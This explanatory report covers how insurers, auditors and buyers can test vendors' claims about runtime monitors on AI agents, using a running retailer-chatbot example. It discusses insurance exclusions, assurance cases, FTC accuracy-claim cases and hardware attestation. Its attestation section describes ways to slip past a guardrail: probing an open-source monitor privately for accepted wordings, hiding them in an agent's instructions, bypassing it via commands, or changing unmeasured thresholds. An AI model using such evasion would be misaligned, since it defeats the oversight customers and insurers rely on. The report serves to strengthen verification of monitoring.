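# What evidence could make an AI monitoring claim credible to a third party

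## Who relies on AI monitoring claims, and why they are hard to check

Runtime monitoring automatically checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use, and can flag, block or escalate what it finds. Companies that sell or run AI systems often tell customers and insurers that their monitoring reduces harm by catching harmful behaviour. Such a statement is a monitoring claim, and the company making it is the vendor, whether it sells the monitor or the AI system that the monitor checks. Relying parties are those who must decide whether to act on the claim, mainly insurers, auditors and buyers. They usually cannot inspect the system themselves, and insurers have few past AI losses from which to judge.

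### What a monitor checks and what it can do

A retailer might use a language model as a customer-service agent that handles one million conversations a month, answering questions, looking up orders and issuing refunds. A monitor on this agent can read its inputs, outputs and tool calls. Inputs are everything that reaches the model, including customers' messages and the documents the agent retrieves, and the monitor scans them for attempts to trick the agent. Outputs are the agent's replies, which might contain another customer's address. Tool calls are the agent's instructions to other software, such as an instruction to refund $400 to a card.

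Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for a plan that the reply doesn't hint at. This is the least settled of the methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes researchers who saw promising early signs but wanted more work on how to build such monitors.

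The monitor may be a list of rules, a small program that scores each message, or a second language model instructed to judge the first. If the monitor gives scores, someone has to choose the threshold at which it reacts. A low threshold produces many false alarms (flags on harmless events), and a high one lets more harmful events through.

A monitor that "catches" a problem may only log it. It could also queue the conversation for staff review, hold a refund until a person approves it, replace a reply with a stock answer, or cut off the agent's access to the payment system. Only a step taken before the reply or payment goes out can prevent that particular harm. A log entry can still help prevent the next one if someone reads it.

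### Three decisions that rest on the claim

An insurer has to set the premium, the limit (the most the policy will pay), the retention (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears first) and the exclusions. *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, an August 2026 briefing from the law firm Browne Jacobson, predicts that monitoring will become a minimum control, much as multi-factor login did in cyber insurance. A company without it would face higher retentions, lower limits or a refusal of cover. The evidence would include error rates, warnings when the system's behaviour drifts, counts of human overrides, audit logs and controls over updates. Insurers would also need to rate how good the monitoring is, which the briefing expects to be harder than confirming that it exists. Most of the market does not yet work this way.

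An auditor has to sign an assurance report that states a conclusion. Other people will rely on the report without repeating the work, so the auditor must decide how much evidence is enough and what they can safely claim.

A buyer must decide whether to deploy the system, perhaps with fewer permissions than the vendor proposes. The vendor's contract offers little protection if that decision turns out badly. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the preceding twelve months, and other model providers offer comparable terms. The large providers indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but the cap still applies to bodily injury, defamation and discrimination, so a company whose agent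 causes one of these harms bears most of the loss.

### A chain of questions

Whichever decision is at stake, the relying party needs answers to the same questions:

1. Is the claim precise enough to test?
2. Did the monitor run on the traffic that the claim covers?
3. Are the records whole?
4. How much does the monitor miss?
5. Did harm fall?
6. Who says so, and what do they stand to gain?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose the retailer's vendor claims that its monitor flags 95% of replies that promise a refund the retailer's policy does not allow. The claim is fairly precise, and an auditor confirms that the monitor ran on all one million conversations and that no log entries are missing. The auditor still does not know whether the 95% rate holds in real conversations, which are messier than the test replies the vendor made to measure it. If the agent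 makes 1,000 such promises in a month and the monitor flags 600, the true detection rate (the share of all harmful events that the monitor flags) is 60%. The auditor could not see this from the logs, because a missed promise leaves the same entry as a harmless reply.

If the vendor is right, the monitor flags 950 of the 1,000. But if staff don't review the flags until the next morning, those 950 customers will already have read the promise and may hold the retailer to it. Something similar happened to Air Canada, which had to honour a nonexistent discount its chatbot had offered, at a cost CSIS puts at 812 Canadian dollars. Even a monitor that caught every such error would not have saved the airline that money if it flagged the error a day later.

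### Why insurers cannot tell good monitoring from bad

The vendor knows how its monitor performs, or could find out, but the insurer sees only a form. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, tested generative AI against nine long-standing criteria of insurability. The technology failed three outright, including the one about this gap in knowledge. The same gap appeared in a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, quoted by CSIS. The survey's organisers warned that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data" because insurers are removed from their customers' use of AI.

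An insurer that cannot check monitoring claims faces adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that the customers with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy cover, so an insurer that cannot tell customers apart ends up with a riskier group than it priced for. A retailer with a neglected monitor can make the same claim on its application as one with a well-maintained monitor. Moral hazard means that a customer takes less care once somebody else bears the loss. After signing, either retailer can save money by laying off the people who read the alerts.

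Having money at risk does not guarantee that an insurer will check a policyholder's claims, and there are signs that underwriters are already too trusting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares two surveys: in one, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in the other, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is suggestive at best, and Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. But the history of cyber insurance also suggests that insurers may not check carefully. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses at length, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced the answers unevenly.

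### Silent cover, exclusions and the first AI policies

For years insurers hardly had to ask about AI, because their policies did not mention it. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology company's professional policy might pay when its software gave bad answers. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that insurers discovered in their ordinary policies some twenty years ago (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Trout and colleagues think the vast majority of the risk from AI agents still falls under such policies, and that nobody has priced it. Insurers worry most that a single fault will repeat many times. In Lyons's example, one badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes a whole defective batch, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

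In January 2026 insurers gained three standard, optional exclusions for generative AI. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts the forms on which most US general liability policies are based. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage under products and completed operations cover. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for insurance agents, describes generative AI under these forms as any machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This clearly includes the retailer's agent. General liability policies never covered a wrongly promised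 refund, but without these exclusions they could cover a reply that defames a competitor or tells a customer to wire a heater dangerously.

W.R. Berkley, a large US insurer, went further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. It applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a policyholder may lose cover if a claimant merely alleges that AI was used.

It is hard to establish how widely insurers are using AI exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026, according to reporting that CSIS cites. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, names Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among those that had filed by then, and counts 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. That count comes from state filings,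 which allow insurers to use an exclusion but do not require them to. AIG had said it had no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

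Meanwhile, a small market now exists for policies that explicitly cover AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold one that pays when a model's measured performance drops below an agreed level. Armilla AI (2026), which sells cover backed by Lloyd's insurers, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in cover and, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company launched, combines the insurance with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Both limits are far below the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement.

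Insurers introduced more kinds of AI cover in the last months of 2026. CFC, a London insurer that had already written AI into seven product lines in June, added it to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November Cowbell launched a separate policy for small US firms that use AI agents. In December the cyber insurer Coalition instead wrote AI into its existing cyber and technology policies, which now cover, for example, lawsuits from customers who say an AI product has got worse over time (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Markets/Coverages*). Verisk, however, had confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

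Some of the new policies tie coverage to monitoring. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the events that trigger Cowbell's policy, including an AI tool acting without a required approval or failing to operate within established controls. Whether the insurer pays a claim under such a clause may depend on the monitor's records. Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A vendor that pays when its own monitor fails has a better reason to be honest than one that only sells software, but it also keeps the records that would be used to settle a disputed claim.

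### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

All of this would be easier if there were an accepted way to judge a monitor. NIST looked into the state of the field and published the results in March 2026 as AI 800-4, the survey by Rao and colleagues. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. The study defines monitoring more broadly than runtime monitoring, as any measurement of an AI system after deployment, and divides it into six categories:

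| Category | What it asks | A difficulty that practitioners or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still do its job? | Too few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and of good quality? | Little research on how people and AI influence each other |
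| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and standards? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | No settled measures of benefit |

Several of these problems directly affect whether a monitoring claim can be checked. Scattered logs make it hard to show that records are complete. According to the survey, correct answers for live traffic are often late, costly or unavailable, and without them nobody can tell how much a monitor misses. Problems common to every category include weak incentives to report incidents, a shortage of qualified staff, and the privacy of users whose conversations an outside checker would need to read. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the study, leaves open how monitoring relates to auditing.

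The survey records what practitioners and researchers said. It does not measure how often monitors fail, so it cannot prove that a particular product does not work. But it is good evidence that in 2025 the people doing this work had no common standard for judging monitors. One participant asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on the market. Another complained that it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

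## Turning a vendor's statement into a claim that can be tested

A claim about forbidden refund promises is already partly testable. Suppose the retailer's vendor instead claims in its brochure that the monitor "stops 95% of harmful responses". If 1,000 of the agent's one million monthly conversations contain a harmful reply, a buyer will probably assume that 950 of those replies never reach a customer, though the vendor could mean much less than that without lying.

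### What the 95% could mean

"Harmful" might cover insults, wrong delivery dates, leaked addresses or promises of refunds that the retailer's policy does not allow. If the vendor counted only insults and threats, its monitor could score 95% and miss every improper refund promise, which is where this retailer loses money. Even with a rule about refunds, two sensible reviewers could disagree over whether "I'm sure we can sort that out for you" is a promise. The vendor and the retailer need a written rule, with rulings on some borderline examples, before anyone starts counting, because a vendor that settles the definition afterwards can pick one that raises its score.

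The next gap is the denominator: 95% of what? Take improper refund promises as the harm, with one such reply in each of 1,000 conversations. The vendor could reach its figure in at least four ways:

| What the vendor counted | How it gets to about 95% | Harmful replies the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful replies | It flagged 950 of 1,000 | 50 |
| Harmful replies that somebody noticed | It flagged 600, and customers complained about 32 more | 400 |
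| Its own flags | It raised 100 flags, and 95 were right | 905 |
| All conversations | It judged 950,000 of 1,000,000 correctly | Possibly all 1,000 |

Only the first row is a detection rate. A vendor can use the second row in good faith, because its records contain only the 632 cases it knows about. The last row is the least informative, because a monitor that never flagged anything would judge 99.9% of conversations correctly.

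The monitor may not see all the traffic either. If it reads only English chats, and 200,000 of the million conversations are in other languages, then even if it does catch 95% of the harmful English chats, it catches only 76% of harmful chats overall, assuming that harm is spread evenly across languages. A figure from May also describes May's model and customers, so it is weak evidence about January, when customers are returning Christmas presents.

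A detection rate is incomplete without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. The monitor might catch 950 of the 1,000 only at a low threshold, where it also flags 2% of harmless conversations, or about 20,000 a month. If the retailer's staff can read only 5,000 flags a month, they will raise the threshold, and the detection rate will drop.

"Stops" suggests that the customer never sees the reply. Whether that is true depends on how the vendor connected the monitor to the agent, especially on what happens when the monitor is slow or crashes. Some systems hold the reply until the check finishes (failing closed). Others send it anyway (failing open), so the monitor stops no replies during an outage.

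Finally, a buyer may hear "95% less harm", but the vendor has not said less than what. The retailer could add a line to the agent's instructions forbidding it to discuss exceptions to the refund policy. If that cut improper promises from 1,000 to 500 at no cost, a monitor that caught 95% of the rest would account for a further reduction of 475, not 950.

### A version that could turn out to be false

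After some negotiation, the retailer and the vendor might agree on this:

> From 1 March to 31 May 2027, monitor version 4.2, set to a threshold of 0.7, will block at least 95% of the agent's replies that promise a refund, discount or credit that version 12 of the retailer's refund policy does not allow. It will do so before the customer sees them, in all text conversations in any language. It will block a reply in no more than 2% of conversations that contain no such promise. Two reviewers appointed by the retailer will judge a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not, against the written rule, and a third will settle disagreements. If anyone changes the agent's model, its instructions or the refund policy, the claim lapses until the reviewers repeat the test.

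The new version of the claim is long, but it can be proved wrong. If the reviewers' work shows that the monitor blocks 900 of every 1,000 improper promises, the vendor was wrong. Working out how many conversations they must read to establish this is harder, since only one in a thousand contains such a promise. The retailer can also learn from negotiating the wording. A vendor that knows its monitor is weak in Spanish will ask to limit the claim to English, which reveals something the brochure left out. The new version doesn't compare the monitored agent with an unmonitored one, so a claim that monitoring leaves customers better off would need separate evidence.

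Some rules lend themselves to more exact treatment. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, translate rules of conduct into linear temporal logic, a notation that engineers use to state how a system must behave over time. One of their customer-service examples is "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." The retailer's rule would become

□(refund promised → policy allows it)

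where □ means "at every step" and the arrow means "if, then". A language model reads the conversation and labels the events in it, and an ordinary algorithm checks the sequence of labels against the formula. In the experiments this combination detected violations better than a language model that judged the whole record by itself. Those judges lost accuracy as the relevant events moved further apart and the rules multiplied. The formula is only as good as the labels, though. Another of the examples requires the agent to greet customers warmly, and no notation can settle what counts as warm.

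Writing rules this way also exposes promises that nobody can break. Alamdari and colleagues give the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice, and note that a payment months later still complies. No log, however long, can therefore prove a breach, because the payment might still arrive. A vendor's assurance that staff will review every flagged conversation has the same defect unless it includes a deadline, such as four hours.

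### Building an assurance case

Even a carefully worded claim covers a system with many parts, while evidence usually concerns one part at a time. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and aviation deal with this by writing an assurance case (called a safety case when the claim is about safety). They break the main claim into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attach evidence to each. They also state their assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

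The vendor should do this work, since it has the system and the data. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a policy report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, likewise recommends that those who release AI systems be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed, for as long as they are in use. This is only a recommendation, so a buyer who wants such proof will generally have to ask for it.

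A small case for the retailer's monitor could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor checked every text conversation | A count of checks, matched to the chat platform's own count of conversations | The platform counts correctly |
| The records are whole | A log in which later changes and deletions show up | Nobody bypassed the log when writing to it |
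| The monitor flags improper promises | The reviewers' judgments on a random sample | The reviewers recognise an improper promise when they see one |
| A flag keeps the reply from the customer | Delivery times, and a trial in which engineers slow the monitor down | The live system has the same settings as the trial |
| The tested system is the one in use | Version records for the monitor, model, instructions and policy | Suppliers announce their changes |

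Multiplying the success rates of each step can show that a vendor's overall claim is false. Suppose that 99% of improper promises pass through the monitor, that it flags 97% of those, and that the block takes effect in time for 98% of the flagged ones. Each rate is higher than the 95% the vendor promised, but together they mean that only 94.1% of improper promises are blocked in time.

The arithmetic is easy to check. Problems more often come from an assumption in the right-hand column that seemed too obvious to test. For instance, the vendor might replace the human reviewers with a language model to save money. If the monitor runs on the same model, both will tend to miss the same replies, so their agreement will be weak evidence that the monitor is accurate.

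A safety case can also fail because its writers assume the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was meant to uncover this sort of hazard, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the people preparing it had assumed from the outset that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A vendor with a product to sell is similarly tempted to assume that the product works. One remedy is to hire somebody to attack the case and list every way in which the main claim could be false even though all the evidence is genuine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that auditors should be able to set the metrics themselves instead of checking the ones the company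 chose. They also want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The last sentence of the retailer's claim does this on a small scale.

### Enforcement over accuracy claims

Regulators have already challenged several vendors over such figures. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a wrong or misleading output. The two limits are equal, so any difference lies in what Pieces meant by "critical" and "severe". Paxton called the figures "likely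 inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and pointed out that the settlement was not financial.

The settlement therefore left the true rate unresolved, but it changed what Pieces must tell its customers. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), writing for the law firm Kelley Drye, report that if Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly and conspicuously disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it. Hospitals had good reason to want both, because to support a rate below one in 100,000 with the usual 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read roughly 300,000 notes without finding a single severe error.

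When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted against Workado in April 2025, it had a measurement to compare with the company's claim. Workado advertised that its tool could tell whether a person or an AI had written a text with 98% accuracy across many kinds of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing showed that the model behind the tool correctly classified about 53% of AI-generated text that was not academic. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the first also covers human writing. The FTC complaint attributes the model's poor performance to its training on abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's customers were mostly marketers, students and other writers. Workado had not built or trained the model itself, and a passage of the complaint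 quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* alleges that it had not tested the tool's performance either.

In assurance-case terms, the 98% rested on the assumption that different kinds of text are much alike. The retailer could have the same problem if its vendor had tuned the monitor on, say, bank customers' complaints. Under the FTC's final order, approved 3–0, Workado may advertise the effectiveness of its detection products only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file yearly compliance reports for four years. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making such a claim.

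Evolv sells AI-powered weapons scanners, and more than 800 US schools were using them when the FTC sued the company in November 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv had promised scanners that would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After school officials increased the sensitivity, the false alarm rate was 50%, according to the complaint. Evolv could perhaps have offered a scanner that caught nearly every knife or one that let laptops and binders through without an alarm, but the schools had paid for a scanner that did both.

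The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the court order. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may no longer make claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labour costs or test results without evidence from tests or other studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. Some schools also gained the right to cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because the FTC thought they had already had a chance to judge the product themselves. A buyer who runs a trial should therefore take measurements during it.

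It is not yet clear which methods the profession accepts for AI products. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note on Workado, the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the standards as still in development and expects them to call for information about how a company tested and trained its model.

Regulators can challenge a vendor's claim even if it contains no percentage. The case closest to a monitoring claim involved NGL Labs, which marketed an anonymous messaging app to teenagers as a safe space with "world class AI content moderation". In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney alleged that the company had falsely claimed its AI filtered out cyberbullying. NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $5 million, but the complaint also covered fake messages, hidden subscription charges and children's privacy, so it is unclear how much of that sum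 was for the moderation claim. The order bars them from misrepresenting what any AI can do, including its ability to filter out cyberbullying. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, lacked adequate support for claiming that it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market or that a photo could not fool its system. The FTC issued its final order against IntelliVision in January 2025.

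### Where the FTC stands in 2026

The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI products, but it still pursues false statements about them. DiResta (2026) describes both tendencies in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. In December 2025 the agency set aside its own order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews, because the possibility of misuse did not show that Rytr had broken the law. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a wrong output is not in itself a violation, but misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are can be deceptive. Overstating a monitor's detection rate seems deceptive under that policy, although the statement is only a proposal and DiResta's account of it does not mention monitors.

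The newest cases involve cruder falsehoods than a wrong percentage. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. They had sold a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's smart devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to conversations, and the firms were reselling email lists. Air AI, which sold business opportunities built around conversational AI, accepted an $18 million judgment, mainly over promises about earnings. CFO Dive reports that its operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

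Buyers can't count on a regulator to test a vendor's figure. All of these cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how much evidence an accuracy claim needs. The settlements also came late. Evolv's order came 26 months after the stabbing, when the schools had already been paying for the scanners for years.

### Questions to put to the vendor in writing

A buyer can ask for the same evidence before signing. Written answers are worth the trouble, because the buyer can attach them to the contract, and because a company that repeats the vendor's figure on an insurance application may put its own cover at risk if the figure is wrong. The retailer could send these:

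1. Which replies and actions do you count as harmful? Please rule on the twenty borderline examples we enclose.
2. Which two counts did you divide to get 95%, and how did you find the harmful replies that the monitor missed?
3. Which of our languages, channels and tool calls does the monitor not check?
4. Where did the test conversations come from, who labelled them, and did you use any of them to build or adjust the monitor?
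5. What threshold did you use, and how many false alarms should we expect from a million conversations at that setting?
6. Does the monitor act before the customer sees the reply, and what happens to the reply if the monitor is slow or offline?
7. Who built the underlying model, and have you tested it yourselves on conversations like ours?
8. Which changes to the agent, the monitor or our policies would make the figure out of date, and how soon will you tell us about yours?
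9. May an auditor of our choice repeat the measurement on our traffic and show the result to our insurer?
10. What result would you accept as proof that the claim is false, and may we cancel if we get it?

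## Proving that the monitor ran

The retailer's negotiated claim specifies monitor version 4.2 at a threshold of 0.7, but the retailer can't observe either one, because it only sends customers' messages to the vendor and gets replies back. The vendor could skip the monitor at busy times, raise the threshold, or replace version 4.2 with a smaller model. Each of these saves computing or staff time. If the monitor costs one cent per conversation, skipping it for half of the million monthly conversations saves the vendor $5,000 a month. The monitor could also stop running by accident, if an engineer turns it off during an outage and forgets to turn it back on.

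### Why the replies reveal so little

A similar problem arises with companies that sell access to language models, because they may secretly answer requests with a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by compressed copies of them. The classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of outputs did better on larger models, but it failed when the provider used the compressed copy for only 20% of requests. A provider might also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

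Newer tests are more sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, and counts the replies that are still surprising after adjusting for the provider's settings. In 13 of 16 set-ups, 200 requests costing less than $0.16 gave it at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that swapped the model on 10% of requests. It never caught the swap in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model.

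A missing monitor is harder to detect than a swapped model because a monitor doesn't change most replies. At the rates in the retailer's claim, about 98 of every 100 conversations would look the same with or without it. The retailer can send test messages that should trigger a block, but a vendor that recognises them can turn the monitor on only for those messages. Better evidence has to come from the machine that is supposed to run the monitor.

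### How hardware attestation works

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from such an environment about which program ran there. The statement identifies the program by its hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if even one character of the file changes.

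Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to prove that a monitor, which they call a guardrail, checked a particular reply. Their design works like this:

1. The vendor loads a program *f*, which contains the monitor and its settings, into the enclave. The hardware computes the program's hash, called the measurement: *m* = Hash(*f*).
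2. The vendor then loads its agent into the running program as a secret input. Every message, reply and tool call must pass through *f*.
3. A customer's message *x* arrives, the agent drafts a reply, and the monitor checks it. The program releases the final reply *r* and computes a commitment to both texts: *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
4. The hardware signs *m* and *d* together, using a key that the vendor cannot extract. The signed document accompanies the reply.

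Anyone who has the message, the reply and the published source code of *f* can now make three checks without access to the machine:

- The signature is valid and leads back to the hardware maker or cloud company. If it does not, somebody may have forged or altered the document.
- The measurement equals the hash of the published program. If it does not, the vendor ran something else, perhaps the same monitor with a different threshold.
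- The commitment equals the hash of the message and reply that the customer actually saw. If it does not, the vendor may have attached a genuine document to the wrong reply.

The agent's instructions stay private, because *m* covers only the program that surrounds the agent.

The credibility of a signed record depends largely on who holds the signing key. In *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, an informational draft and not yet a standard, Chueayen (2026) proposes a compact receipt that ties a decision to the hash of a request and is signed with the issuer's own key. Such a receipt would stop a vendor from changing its account later, but it would not show that the account was true. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A related draft that Chueayen mentions would add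 evidence from the hardware to the receipt, which deals with that objection.

### A working version and its price

Jin and colleagues built their system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram, and ran it in enclaves rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). To test it, they changed a line of the monitor's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. These trials confirm that the researchers put the parts together correctly, but they did not include attacks on the hardware or attempts to fool the monitor.

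The enclave made the monitor and the agent 25% to 38% slower. With Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the average check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and writing the reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the signed document added about 98 milliseconds, so the customer would wait roughly a second longer in all. Verifying the signed document took about 5 milliseconds.

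The server cost $0.192 per hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because everything the monitor needs, including an operating system, has to fit in the enclave's memory. That is about $140 a month. Even if the retailer's traffic needed ten of these servers, they would cost far less than the wages of one person reading flags.

Such a small machine was enough partly because neither the agent's model nor Llama Guard ran on it. The program in the enclave called both over the internet. The attestation therefore proves that the program sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard and acted on the answer, but not which model produced that answer. The retailer would still face the problem of model substitution, now by a supplier it may never have heard of.

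Running the monitor's model inside the enclave closes this gap, but a large model needs a graphics processor (GPU) with the same protection. GPUs with this protection are now fast enough. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off. When well configured, the protected machine handled 1% to 3% less work. With standard software it handled 30% to 40% less, mostly because of avoidable settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and did not measure how long attestation takes. But Cai and colleagues had already found a loss of under 3% on an older NVIDIA chip under heavy load, so a vendor can no longer plausibly refuse to run the monitor this way because it would be too slow.

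### Why proof of execution is not proof of safety

In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 54% of the unsafe examples in ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations. If the retailer's monitor did no better on refund promises, it would miss 460 of the 1,000 improper ones each month. Each of those 460 replies would still carry a valid and accurate attestation, because the monitor did check it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one maker's enclaves, explains that attestation proves what code was loaded but not that the code is correct.

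A dishonest vendor can also get past a monitor without altering it. Jin and colleagues require the monitor to be open source, because otherwise outsiders couldn't compute the expected measurement. But this lets the vendor test wordings in private until it finds some that the monitor accepts, then write them into the agent's secret instructions. In their example, a financial news agent gives false advice along with a genuine proof. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the monitor altogether. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the vendor add only text instructions, not programs, after the hardware has taken its measurement.

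The proof does not cover anything the vendor can change after that moment. Suppose the threshold of 0.7 is in a separate file that the program reads at start-up. The vendor could set the threshold so high that the monitor never reacts, without changing *m*. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar found gaps of this kind in a live service. The service's attestation covered neither the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) nor the software that served the model, and one component assembled its code at start-up instead of running a fixed, measured version. A buyer should ask for a list of everything the measurement covers before asking for attestations.

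### Other ways to check

**Attestable audits.** An enclave can also be used to test a monitor, rather than to run it in service. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for testing AI models that should also work for monitors. The vendor can first make a smaller version of its model inside an enclave, which certifies where the copy came from. For the audit, the vendor uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test questions and scoring code. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score, in a signed document that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test and is added to a public log. When a customer later uses the service, another enclave confirms that the model answering has the same hash as the audited model.

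Neither side has to show its secrets to the other, and the buyer learns something about quality, which proof of execution alone doesn't provide. But the prototype cost about 48 times as much to run as an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares the unprotected processor with the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, so the newer protected GPUs should remove much of it.

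**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a third party rely on mathematics instead of trusting hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it produces a proof that those weights, applied to this input, give this output. Software makes this possible by rewriting the model's arithmetic as equations over whole numbers. Many of these equations are sums with a huge number of terms, and a procedure called sumcheck reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* rounds of random questions. A sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a vendor that cheated would almost certainly give a wrong answer in at least one. Checking is therefore quick, but the vendor still has to work through every term to answer the questions.

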